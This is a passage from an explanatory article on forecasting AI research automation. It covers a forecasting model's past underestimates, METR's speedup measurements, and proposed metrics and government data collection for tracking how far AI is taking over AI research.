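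The last row comes from the group's detailed model, which had performed poorly. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions. They used only the simulations that fit METR's estimate, but if the model is wrong in some basic way, those simulations may match the present for the wrong reasons. The forecast also moved later when they required AI's speedup in May to have been 1.2, so it is sensitive to how quickly AI's contribution grew.

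The forecasters have good reason to expect much faster automation than they did in the summer, because their earlier model underestimated a trend that METR has now measured. The evidence is weaker for compounding, in which each improvement makes the next one easier. Showing that would require measurements from several generations of models.

### Measurements that could settle the dispute

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over research and what effects this has. Some require experiments, such as comparing people, AI agents and mixed teams on the same tasks. Others rely on staff surveys, software that tracks how researchers spend their time, or company records of spending and staff numbers. No measure is reliable alone. A rising share of spending on compute, for example, could mean that AI is replacing researchers,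 or only that the company is training larger models.

Combined with the lists in Cunningham and colleagues and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, these proposals cover every term in Burtsev's formula:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Research gain from better AI (a) | Randomly assign researchers to newer or older models | Short tasks may differ from months of research |
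| Share that survives development (χ) | Follow AI-written work into the next model and count defects found later | The company must label and track each contribution |
| Rising difficulty (σ) | Compare growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort | Companies keep the figures secret |
| Delay (τ) | Record how long a better model takes to affect the next one | Several models are in development at once |
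| Transfer between companies | Trace how improvements at one company affect research at others | Staff and ideas move informally |

METR's pilot study with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, an early version of the first measurement, found a 1.8-fold speedup on one research task. If that figure applied to research as a whole, it would reach the 15% threshold only if the two models were within about four index points of each other. Repeating the trial with each new model and a wider range of tasks would show whether the gain per point was rising.

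A company could test how much compute limits research by randomly giving some teams extra labour and others extra compute, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little, the two are strong complements, and a shortage of compute will soon limit what extra AI labour can add.

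Human and machine work should be counted separately. Suppose that one improvement takes 100 hours of researchers' time and 1,000 hours of computing, and the next takes 50 hours of their time and 10,000 hours of computing. If researchers' time is the bottleneck, the second may arrive sooner even though it takes ten times as much computing. Sunehag gives this as a reason why improvements can arrive faster while each requires more total work. If a company reported only the release dates of its new models, outsiders could not tell this from real compounding.

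Many of the most useful figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with how companies divide their compute, how much of their research spending goes to compute, and how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions such as whether to begin a training run. Outside groups can already estimate some figures from public sources, such as the number of researchers at each company. But nobody outside the companies has data on how much the companies spend running AI for their own research, and without it the return to research in Cunningham and colleagues' condition remains a guess.
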